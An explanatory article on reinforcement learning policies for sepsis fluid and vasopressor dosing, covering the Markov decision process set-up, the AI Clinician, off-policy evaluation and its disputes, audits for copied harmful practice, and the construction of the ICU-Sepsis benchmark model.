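# Formal verification and explanation of reinforcement learning policies for sepsis treatment

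## Sepsis treatment as a sequence of dosing decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure brought on by an infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline for adults (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Much of the intensive care for sepsis consists of two dosing decisions that doctors make repeatedly over several days: how much intravenous fluid to give, and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to make both decisions with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards that follow actions to learn a rule for choosing them. The learned rule, called a policy, takes a patient's recorded condition and returns a dose of each treatment.

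A learned policy sets doses for hundreds of patient conditions or more, too many for doctors to review reliably one at a time. Researchers try to make such policies easier to inspect in two ways. Formal verification uses an algorithm to compute, within a mathematical model of the patient, whether the policy meets a specified requirement, such as a limit on the probability of death. Explanation methods estimate which of the patient's measurements influence the doses.

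### Fluids, vasopressors and what doctors measure

In sepsis the blood vessels widen and leak, and too little blood reaches the organs. Fluid refills the circulation, and a vasopressor tightens the vessels. Doctors usually start with fluid. Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 millilitres of a salt solution per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram adult), then a vasopressor if the blood pressure stays low. When fluid alone cannot maintain the blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) reports a hospital mortality above 40 per cent for these patients.

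Doctors judge blood pressure by the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Below roughly 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls as MAP falls, so too little vasopressor deprives them of blood. However, raising MAP well above that level has not reduced mortality. Prescott and colleagues recommend an initial target of 65 mm Hg, or 60–65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over, partly because a trial comparing targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mm Hg found no difference in mortality. More patients on the higher target developed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disturbance, but among those with long-standing high blood pressure, fewer needed kidney replacement therapy. In a later trial of 2,463 older patients, 41.0 per cent died within 90 days under a lower target and 43.8 per cent under usual care, and the patients on the lower target received less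 vasopressor.

Fluid is similarly risky in both directions, since too little leaves the organs short of blood and too much collects in the tissues and lungs. An observational study of 612 American hospitals, which the guideline panel cites, found lower mortality among patients who received a moderate volume (around 4 litres) than among those who received about 1.6 or 6.1 litres. Doctors tend to give more fluid to patients who look sicker, so this comparison cannot by itself establish that the volume caused the difference in mortality. The same problem affects anything a program learns from hospital records.

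Doctors also use blood lactate to assess circulation. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes, and doctors treat a high value as a warning of poor blood flow even when blood pressure looks acceptable. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* include lactate in the definition of septic shock, which requires both a level above 2 millimoles per litre and a need for vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 or more, despite adequate fluid.

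Intensive-care units measure a patient's overall condition with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, and blood clotting) gets 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. A sudden rise of 2 points or more in someone with a known or suspected infection counts as sepsis. The score did not change from 1996 until 2025, when *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised its thresholds and added newer forms of organ support. Most of the sepsis policies studied so far predate the revision and use the old version.

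Evidence to guide dosing is limited after the first few hours. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) allow either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy after the first 30 millilitres per kilogram, depending on the patient and the hospital. A large multicentre trial found no difference in 90-day mortality between starting vasopressors early and starting them late. Doctors can therefore adjust fluids and vasopressors at any hour, but they have no well-tested rule for tailoring the doses to each patient. Reinforcement learning researchers hoped to find one.

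### The Markov decision process

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers first write the treatment down as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, did so for a public benchmark that other researchers can download and test their algorithms on. Time runs in blocks of four hours. The parts are these:

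- A **state** *s* is a summary of the patient's condition during one block: blood pressure, lactate, other laboratory values, age and so on. Two further states stand for survival and death.
- An **action** *a* is the treatment for the block. It combines one of 5 fluid levels with one of 5 vasopressor levels, which makes 25 actions.
- The **transition probability** *p(s, a, s′)* is the probability that a patient in state *s* who receives action *a* will be in state *s′* four hours later.
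- The **reward** *R* is a number that the model issues after each step. Here it is 1 when the patient reaches the survival state, which means being alive at 90 days, and 0 at every other step.
- A **policy** *π* gives the action for each state, or a probability for each of the 25 actions.

The dose levels come from the AI Clinician, a system introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). Most later work builds on this system. For each treatment, its designers reserved one level for "none" and divided the non-zero doses in their records into four groups with equal numbers of doses.

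| Level | Fluid (millilitres per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The grid is coarse at high doses. A 70-kilogram patient who receives the guideline's 2.1 litres in three hours falls into the same fluid level as one who receives 600 millilitres, so the model represents both as the same dose.

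The **return** of one patient's stay is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk a little for every step of delay:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's quality, *J(π)*, is the average return over all the patients the model can generate under that policy. Choudhary and colleagues set γ to 1 and gave a single reward of 1 for survival, so *J(π)* is the probability that a patient in the model survives. Komorowski and colleagues used rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with γ at 0.99. Over a 72-hour record, this discounting makes an outcome in the last block count about a sixth less than one in the first.

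Given all the transition probabilities, finding the best policy is a matter of calculation. Write *V(s)* for the return that a patient now in state *s* can expect under policy *π*. It satisfies

V(s) = Σ p(s, π(s), s′) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s′*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient can move only to a better state worth 0.90 or a worse one worth 0.60. If a moderate dose of fluid leads to the better state with probability 0.7, it is worth 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81. If a large dose leads there with probability 0.5, it is worth 0.75, and the moderate dose wins. An algorithm called policy iteration starts from an arbitrary policy, works out *V* for every state, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes.

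The model depends on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. Suppose two patients have identical readings at noon, but one has been recovering since dawn and the other has been getting worse. If the state holds only the noon readings, the model predicts the same future for both and the policy recommends the same dose. Habli and colleagues point out that a policy that disregards earlier states can recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, which goes against usual practice.

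A modeller can reduce the problem by including some of the patient's history in the state. For example, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes the patient's fluid total and highest vasopressor dose so far. Komorowski and colleagues checked how long patients stayed in each state and found the pattern that a Markov process would produce. This check is reasonable but partial, because it does not test whether the path a patient took to a state affects which state comes next.

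### Learning without trying anything

In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. A program learning a board game adjusts its play after seeing how each game ends, perhaps over millions of games, and a bad move harms no one. Because a program can't safely experiment with doses on septic patients, sepsis researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of past cases without treating anyone.

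Most studies take their cases from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from over forty thousand intensive-care patients, collected between 2001 and 2012 at a teaching hospital in Boston. Researchers can use it after completing a data protection course and signing a data use agreement. The records include timestamped vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and fluids, so a researcher can divide each stay into four-hour blocks and turn it into a trajectory of alternating states and actions, ending with whether the patient lived.

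Such a trajectory gives limited guidance on dosing. Choudhary and colleagues describe the feedback as evaluative, not instructive. A record shows that a patient died, but not which of a dozen or more dosing decisions was wrong or what the right dose would have been. It also gives the outcome only for the treatment the doctors chose, so the database does not show how the same patient would have responded to half the fluid.

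Offline learning differs most from learning by trial in that the learner can't test its estimates. A trial-based learner that overrates an action will eventually take it, see a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner has only the recorded data. If three patients in a certain state happened to receive a very high vasopressor dose and all three lived, the program may rate that dose as excellent, with no further cases to correct it. Pei and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. A program that imitates the recorded doctors stays close to the evidence but can only reproduce their practice. A program that maximises estimated outcomes might improve on that practice, but it tends to favour rarely used treatments, whose estimates are the least reliable. Offline methods differ largely in how they limit this tendency.

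### The AI Clinician and its successors

The AI Clinician was built from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III. Its designers described each four-hour block by 48 variables, from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They grouped the blocks into 750 states, counted how often patients moved between states under each action, and ran policy iteration on the result. As a crude restraint on the policy, they dropped transitions seen fewer than five times and allowed only treatments that doctors had given reasonably often in the same state. Because the grouping involves chance, they repeated the whole process 500 times and kept the policy with the highest conservative estimate of value on held-out patients.

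They then tested that policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, again without treating anyone. They estimated its value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have given patients a vasopressor 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the test data. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were "on average reliably higher" in value than those of human clinicians, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Other researchers have disputed whether this evaluation supports that conclusion. The designers called for prospective trials before any use at the bedside.

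The AI Clinician's policy is a table with one row per state and one recommended action in each row. The earliest neural-network alternative came before the AI Clinician's publication. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) fed the patient's measurements straight into a network, without grouping them into states. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, the network chose among the same kind of 5-by-5 grid of doses and received its reward at the end of the stay. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later replaced the AI Clinician's core algorithm with another neural-network method. A network can respond to small differences between patients whom a 750-row table would place in the same row. However, its policy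 consists of numerical weights, so nobody can read the recommended actions directly from it.

By 2026 researchers were also using language models to choose doses. Pei and colleagues trained one to imitate doctors' doses from a short text version of the patient's readings, such as a heart rate of 74 marked as normal. They restrict its output to the valid dose levels, which gives an exact probability for each of the 25 actions. The program samples several candidate actions from those probabilities, and a separate numerical model, trained on patient outcomes, picks among them. Once the dose is final, another language model writes a rationale in clinical terms. Pei and colleagues chose this order so that a fluent justification could not influence the treatment, but it also means that the rationale does not record how the program chose the dose.

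## Why a learned dosing policy is hard to audit

Before a hospital uses a learned policy to recommend doses, someone has to judge whether its doses would have been better or worse for past patients than the ones their doctors chose. Four obstacles make this hard to judge.

Hospital records show outcomes only for the doses that doctors chose, and doctors based those choices partly on how sick a patient looked. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) calls anything that affects both the treatment and the outcome a confounder. No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so someone with clinical knowledge has to argue that they do.

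Doctors also disagree about the right dose. A researcher can check a scan-reading program against biopsy results, but no comparable test shows which sepsis dose was correct. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics by the AI Clinician's designers, lists how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when to start them among the questions that decades of research have left open. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the influence of these treatments on individual outcomes "largely unknowable". A policy's departure from the doctor's dose is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an error or an improvement.

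A neural network outputs doses without reasons, and even the AI Clinician's readable table lists only the dose. Its designers, Komorowski and colleagues, trained a second model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), to predict from a patient's measurements whether the policy would give a drug, then ranked the measurements by their importance to the prediction. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) objected that such a ranking covers all patients at once and can't explain any single dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the ranking doesn't work for individual patients, but defended it as a summary of what drives the policy overall.

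Finally, a single average score doesn't show which patients a policy helps and which it harms. In a hypothetical hospital, 90 per cent of patients are mildly ill and 10 per cent severely ill. A new policy raises survival among the mild cases from 90 to 93 per cent and lowers it among the severe ones from 50 to 35 per cent, yet overall survival rises from 86 to 87.2 per cent. Sepsis policies carry a similar risk. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated the rarely tried alternative above treatments with known poor outcomes.

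### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses data from other decision makers to estimate how a policy would perform. The AI Clinician's main score came from one such method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have.

Write *π(a|s)* for the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and *b(a|s)* for the probability that the doctors did. The evaluator has to estimate *b* from the records. The weight of patient *i*, whose stay lasted *T* blocks, is a product of one ratio per block:

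wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

A treatment that the policy favours and doctors seldom gave gets a ratio above 1, so that the few patients who received it stand in for the many who would have. With *N* patients and returns *G*, the basic estimate of the policy's value is

V(IS) = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / N

This estimate is unbiased: if *b* is right and the doctors sometimes gave every treatment the policy recommends, its average over many datasets is the true value. For a single dataset it can be wildly off, because one patient with an enormous weight can dominate the sum. The weighted form divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

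V(WIS) = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed return. In exchange, it is biased, though the bias shrinks as the data grow. The AI Clinician study used this form.

How many patients does such an estimate really rest on? The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

If all weights are equal, it is *N*. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1.

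If a policy gives one fixed action in each state, and doctors chose that action half the time at each of 10 steps, a patient's whole treatment matches the policy with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 17 of 17,000 patients would match. Each of them has a weight of 1,024 and every other patient has a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is about 17. If the true survival rate under the policy is 80 per cent, a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 patients extends roughly 19 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a policy that saves lives from one that increases deaths.

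Evaluators accept the bias of the weighted form because the basic form can produce a survival probability above 1. In the same example, if 25 patients happen to match instead of 17, and 20 of them survive, the basic estimate is 1,024 × 20 / 17,000, or 1.20. The weighted estimate is 20/25, or 0.80.

The example also assumes only ten steps, while the average stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues was 13 blocks. At that length, the example leaves two patients. Evaluators can give a policy's second-choice actions a small probability so that near-matches count a little, but they are then scoring a slightly different policy.

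Weights computed from real data can be just as lopsided. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied offline reinforcement learning to drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. In one evaluation, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent, whereas a common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵. This happened even though the policy was trained with conservative Q-learning, which penalises high value estimates for treatments absent from the data.

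Two other families of estimator are designed to do better. Fitted Q evaluation drops the weights and trains a regression model on the recorded transitions to predict the return if the policy made every later decision. Its estimates vary less, but it has to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, but like fitted Q evaluation, it cannot recover information missing from the records.

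### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on sepsis before the AI Clinician was published. Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote the study. The team took 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III and grouped their readings into 750 states. They then split the data at random into training and test sets 50 times and learned a policy from each training set. The unweighted estimates spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100.

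The learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors when evaluated with a weighted doubly robust estimator. Its estimates also varied less than those for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. But the median estimates for all the policies were close together, and the apparent advantage vanished when the team switched to a weighted estimator that used no model. The team concluded that every estimator they tried was unreliable for sepsis, because outcomes are known only at the end of a stay and few stays match the policy throughout.

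The learned policy was also unstable. With 100 states, rerunning the grouping algorithm from four different random starting points produced treatment recommendations that agreed with those from the first run only 26 per cent of the time.

Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician. Their best evidence was a figure in the original paper comparing the policies over 500 repetitions of the modelling process. In most repetitions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors, which, taken at face value, means septic patients do better untreated. Jeter and colleagues attributed this result to the scoring method. When a very sick patient dies despite full treatment, the death counts against the doctors but barely affects the score of a policy that would have done something different. A policy could therefore score well by departing from the doctors' decisions in the hard cases.

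They also tried to rebuild the system and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mm Hg for hours while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. Other objections were that the reward ignores blood pressure during treatment and that the four-hour blocks can put a fall in pressure and the response to it in the same row of data.

Komorowski and colleagues answered most of this in their reply:

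- The weighted estimate for the no-drug policy discards everyone who received a drug, so it describes only the healthiest patients and nobody should compare it with the other scores. If the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do.
- The rebuilt system used 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, with one-hour blocks and a different model. Its behaviour, and certainly its behaviour on one patient, cannot be held against the original.
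- In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended action to more than 5 per cent of patients, so the recommendations were not exotic.
- When they simulated 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' policy, the model predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data.

The designers are right about the rebuilt system. Their answer on the no-drug policy is weaker, because it concedes that a weighted estimate can end up describing only the healthiest patients. Readers therefore need to know which patients contributed most to the AI Clinician's own score. The designers could have reported the effective sample size and how ill the heavily weighted patients were, but their reply gives neither. The policy's frequent use of vasopressor shows little more than that it is not a no-treatment policy. Jeter and colleagues also overreach when they suggest that the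 program learned to exploit the weights, since policy iteration does not use them. The designers used the weights afterwards, when they picked one policy out of 500 by its estimated value, and that selection could have favoured a policy that scored well because of how patients were weighted.

The 5 per cent figure offers limited reassurance. If doctors choose the recommended action 5 per cent of the time, the probability that they choose it three times in a row is 1 in 8,000. The close match on mortality tests the model under the doctors' own treatment, where data are plentiful, but not under treatments they seldom gave.

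Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use as a medical device. The designers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" and called off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem.

### Later evidence on the estimates

*Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers set up the Markov decision process. Under some combinations of the two, random policies beat the trained ones.

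*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared two estimators, LURE and DRL, on the same MIMIC-III sepsis data and simple policies. Only LURE allows for treatments missing from the data. Values are based on the SOFA score, so lower is better.

| Policy | DRL estimate (95% interval) | LURE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give intravenous fluid | 66.29 (63.78–68.79) | 62.10 (60.16–64.04) |
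| Never give it | 67.15 (62.42–71.88) | 68.63 (67.03–70.22) |

DRL estimates do not distinguish the two policies, while LURE estimates rank fluid clearly higher. The data cannot show which estimator to trust, because that depends on an assumption about what the records leave out. This problem arises even for a very simple question about a sepsis policy, with two actions instead of 25.

Another approach is to check the weights before trusting any estimate built on them. Statisticians who study treatment effects routinely do this by testing covariate balance. If the evaluator has estimated *b* correctly, and the recorded state includes everything that doctors acted on, then dividing each patient's contribution by the probability of the treatment received should give the treatment groups the same average age, lactate and so on. A remaining difference means that the model of the doctors is wrong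 or that something is missing from it. Passing the test is necessary for a valid comparison but not sufficient.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, ran this test on the standard sepsis set-up, with 25 actions and up to 18 blocks. Earlier studies with continuous patient states had not modelled the doctors' choices, so the team trained its own models of them. On patients held out for testing, the weights made the groups more alike for only the first two blocks. Restricting the problem to five fluid levels extended the improvement to four blocks. By the same arithmetic as before, 25 actions give 15,625 possible treatment sequences after three blocks, nearly one for every patient in the AI Clinician's cohort.

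Evaluators usually reduce the influence of extreme weights by capping them or by dividing them by their total, as the weighted estimate above does. Either method made balance appear to hold for the whole stay, but Spear and colleagues showed that much of this improvement is an artefact. Over a long stay, nearly every patient hits the cap, so the weights become equal and the weighted comparison becomes the same as the raw one. Dividing by the total has much the same effect once each treatment sequence has only a patient or so left. They conclude that either existing sepsis studies run a high risk of bias or the available balance tests cannot handle so many steps, and in both cases the studies cannot be called statistically robust.

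### Policies that copy harmful practice

Even a reliable estimate of a policy's average performance would not show what it does for particular patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that these systems can reproduce bad practice. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), Ren and Liao looked for one way this could happen. When doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, doctors reduce the vasopressor dose even though the patient is getting worse. The records show high lactate followed by a lower dose, with the reason unlabeled. A program that imitates the records may learn to lower the dose when lactate is high.

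MedDT and HCT-RL are neural networks trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates doctors and takes the previous doses as part of its input, while HCT-RL gets only the patient's measurements and learns partly from estimated outcomes. MedDT did better on the usual scores. Its mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Fitted Q evaluation gave it 65.29 against 63.43, a small gap given that each figure has an uncertainty of about 1 point.

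One test replaced every test patient's lactate readings with a fixed value, left everything else unchanged, and repeated this at 15 levels from very low to very high. As lactate rose, HCT-RL steadily increased treatment, by about 10 per cent in all. MedDT cut treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate, then partly reversed the cut at the highest levels. Another test lowered blood pressure, first alone and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor faster in the second case, while MedDT's response was almost the same in both. On MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, MedDT gave less vasopressor to the patients with more signs of shock.

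The audit found behaviour that neither standard score had flagged, which is a good reason to run such tests. The explanation for that behaviour is less certain. Spear and colleagues describe the standard sepsis cohort as excluding palliative patients, and Ren and Liao follow the same data pipeline, so it is unclear how many withdrawals of care were left for MedDT to copy. The two networks also differ in their inputs, their training objective and their use of outcomes, and which difference mattered can't be determined from the comparison. The lactate result comes from one training run on one database, and it doesn't separate fluid from vasopressor. There may also be no real patient whose lactate rises sharply while every other reading stays the same. Ren and Liao present the audit as a screen that a policy should pass before it reaches patients, and they say that a policy that passes still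 needs a clinical trial.

### Making a language model's policy scorable

Calculating importance weights requires the probability of each action under the policy, which a language model that writes free-text advice does not supply. Pei and colleagues' design provides these probabilities, even after the second model has chosen among the sampled candidates. Using a doubly robust method on held-out MIMIC-III patients, they estimated that the policy scored 0.214 higher than an estimated clinician reference on their reward scale (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result.

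The sampling step also limits how far the policy can depart from the imitating model. If the program draws four candidates, the policy's probability of choosing an action at any one step is less than four times the imitating model's, so a 2 per cent probability can rise to at most about 8 per cent. Over 10 steps, the bound on this ratio grows to 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the sampling step does not by itself prevent the collapse in effective sample size. Pei and colleagues note that staying close to the imitating model does not guarantee enough recorded cases for every action the policy selects. The agreement between the two estimators is mildly reassuring, but both use the same records, and a confounder missing from those records could bias both in the same direction.

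### Exact answers about a model

Formal verification avoids the shortage of matching patients by analyzing a model instead of the records, so no past patient needs to have followed the policy. Once a researcher specifies the transition probabilities and the policy, the probability of survival follows from a system of equations with one unknown per state, like the equation for *V(s)* given earlier. A computer can solve this system almost exactly for a model with a few hundred states. The answer doesn't vary between runs, as a simulation's does. When the AI Clinician's designers simulated patients in batches of 2,500, the predicted mortality had a standard deviation of 0.86 percentage points between batches. Researchers can also run the calculation from the sickest states alone, to find bad results that a good average could hide.

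All of this depends on trusting the model, whose transition probabilities come from the same records, with the same gaps and confounders. If 20 patients in some state received a large dose and 16 of them improved, the model holds a probability of 0.8, and the solver treats that number as exact although 20 patients are too few to estimate it precisely. Gottesman and colleagues' learned model put the value of the learned policy at around 70, which would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in under a day. With their rewards and discounting, a value of 50 already corresponded to no deaths, and the doctors' actual value was about 30. The model's estimates varied far less than the ones from importance sampling.

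## How hospital records become a model that can be checked

An exact calculation needs a complete model, with a probability for every possible change in a patient's state. Choudhary and colleagues built such a model, ICU-Sepsis, partly because research teams kept deriving slightly different MDPs from the same MIMIC-III records. Their files contain only averages and transition probabilities, so anyone can download them without signing a data use agreement. Building the model required many choices about how to clean, group and count the data, and those choices limit what we can conclude from a later proof about the model.

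### From charts to rows of measurements

The construction starts with the AI Clinician's code, which selects the sepsis patients and turns their charts into a table with one row per four-hour block. KyungJoong Kim posted a Python port of this code, *sepsis_def.py*, on GitHub. The program pairs an antibiotic with a laboratory culture if the culture came within 24 hours after the antibiotic, or the antibiotic within 72 hours after the culture, and uses the earlier of the two as the presumed onset of infection. It also deletes implausible readings, such as a heart rate above 250 or a lactate above 30, and fills gaps by carrying the last reading forward for a limited time, for instance 2 hours for heart rate and 48 hours for weight.

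Some of the values in the table are estimates. If a chart gives an oxygen flow of 2 litres a minute but not the fraction of oxygen the patient breathed, the program may enter 28 per cent. If the chart has no consciousness score, the program derives one from the sedation score. The deepest sedation becomes a 3, the lowest possible consciousness score, so the SOFA calculation can record brain failure in a patient whom doctors have sedated.

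Choudhary and colleagues also point to a second Python version of this code and describe its results as equivalent, with minor differences. Its developers, Subramanian and Killian, report in *mimic sepsis* that they fixed numerous bugs and replaced the original method of filling gaps because nobody could reproduce its output. The AI Clinician used version 1.3 of MIMIC-III, while ICU-Sepsis uses version 1.4, and this difference can change which patients qualify. Two teams that follow the same procedure may therefore start from different tables.

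For ICU-Sepsis, each row has 47 features. They cover age and other personal details, vital signs, blood chemistry, liver function and clotting, blood gases, severity scores such as SOFA, fluid balance, vasopressor dose, and whether the patient is on a ventilator.

### Grouping patients into states

No two rows have identical values in all 47 features, so a table of transitions between exact conditions would contain almost nothing but single cases. Choudhary and colleagues follow the AI Clinician in grouping similar rows with k-means clustering. The algorithm works as follows:

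1. Put every feature on a common scale, so that a difference in blood pressure and a difference in potassium are comparable.
2. Choose starting points for the cluster centres, spread well apart. (This refinement is called k-means++.)
3. Assign each row to the nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average of its rows, and repeat from step 3 until the assignments settle.

A patient's state during a block is then the number of the cluster that contains the row. The AI Clinician had roughly 750 clusters. Choudhary and colleagues removed the states in which no dose occurred often enough to study and added three states for the end of a stay, for a total of 716. The package's PyPI page, *The ICU-Sepsis Environment*, lists death as state 713 and survival as state 714. Numbering starts at 0, so states 0 to 712 are the 713 clusters of living patients.

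About 17,000 patients, with an average of 13.27 blocks each, provide around 226,000 rows, or roughly 317 per cluster. More clusters would describe patients in more detail but leave fewer rows in each for estimating what happens next.

Clustering loses clinical detail. If half the patients in a cluster have a mean arterial pressure of 58 mm Hg and the other half have 72, the cluster's centre is at 65, the usual treatment target, although half the patients are well below it. Any policy on this model must give both groups the same dose. Averaging also turns yes-or-no features into fractions, so a centre may have a value of 0.4 for ventilation, although each patient is either on a ventilator or not. Because the features share a common scale, k-means gives an unusual potassium level about as much influence as an equally unusual blood pressure, whatever their importance for dosing.

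The neural-network approach of Raghu and colleagues avoids this loss, but it doesn't produce a finite table of transitions that an algorithm can solve exactly.

Clustering also depends on the randomly chosen starting centres. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of the model from different random starts, found no significant differences in their properties, and published one. This is reassuring about averages such as overall survival, but less so about individual recommendations, which varied widely between clusterings in tests by Gottesman and colleagues.

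### Counting what happened next

Once every row has a state and a dose, the transition probabilities are proportions. Let *C(s, a, s′)* be the number of times that patients in state *s* received action *a* and were in state *s′* in the next block, and let *C(s, a)* be the total number of times that patients in *s* received *a*. The estimate is

p(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

In an invented example, doctors gave moderate fluid and no vasopressor 40 times to patients in state 212. Afterwards, 18 patients were in a better state, 12 were in a worse one and 6 were still in state 212. The other 4 records ended there, with 3 patients alive at 90 days and 1 dead. In the model, this dose in state 212 therefore has a probability of 18/40 = 0.45 of leading to the better state, 0.30 to the worse one, 0.15 to no change, 0.075 to survival and 0.025 to death.

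A move to the death state means that the patient's record ended after that four-hour block and that the patient had died by day 90. The data cover at most 48 hours after the presumed onset of sepsis, so the last transition can represent weeks of omitted care rather than four hours. After survival or death, the model moves to a third added state and stays there, which closes the episode.

Proportions from very few cases are unreliable, so Choudhary and colleagues set a threshold. An action is *admissible* in a state only if the records contain it there often enough, and they raised the required number from the AI Clinician's 5 to 20. (Their text puts the requirement at "at least" 20 occurrences and their formula at more than 20, so the status of a dose given exactly 20 times is unclear.)

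This threshold excludes many combinations of state and dose. The 713 clusters and 25 actions make 17,825 combinations, so the 226,000 rows average fewer than 13 per combination. Even if doctors had spread their choices to bring as many combinations as possible up to the threshold, about 40 per cent would fall short. Doctors actually concentrate on a few usual doses, so the true share must be higher.

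### The baselines

Choudhary and colleagues computed the probability of survival under three policies. The first chooses among the 25 actions at random. The second imitates the doctors by choosing each action as often as they did in that state. The third is the best policy for the model, which they found by value iteration, a method similar to the policy iteration described earlier. They did the same for a variant that keeps the AI Clinician's threshold of 5.

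| | Survival, threshold 20 | Blocks per stay, threshold 20 | Survival, threshold 5 | Blocks per stay, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | 0.78 | 9.45 | 0.74 | 12.6 |
| Estimated clinician policy | 0.78 | 9.22 | 0.77 | 9.8 |
| Best policy for the model | 0.88 | 10.99 | 0.96 | 24.8 |
| Actual records | 0.77 | 13.27 | 0.77 | 13.27 |

The agreement between 0.78 for the clinician policy and 0.77 in the records is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. If a modeller builds the model by counting every recorded step and then simulates the doctors' mixture of doses, the simulated patients visit each state as often, on average, as the real ones did. Average survival and length of stay then match the records exactly, even if the Markov assumption is false. This also largely explains the close match on mortality that the AI Clinician's designers reported to their critics.

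By the same reasoning, the lengths of stay should also match, but one is 9.22 blocks and the other is 13.27. The difference must come from the processing around the counts, such as removing states and handling rare doses, or from a difference in how steps were counted for the two figures. Rare doses seem to explain little of it, because lowering the rare-dose threshold to 5 only raises the length from 9.22 to 9.8 blocks. Choudhary and colleagues do not explain the difference.

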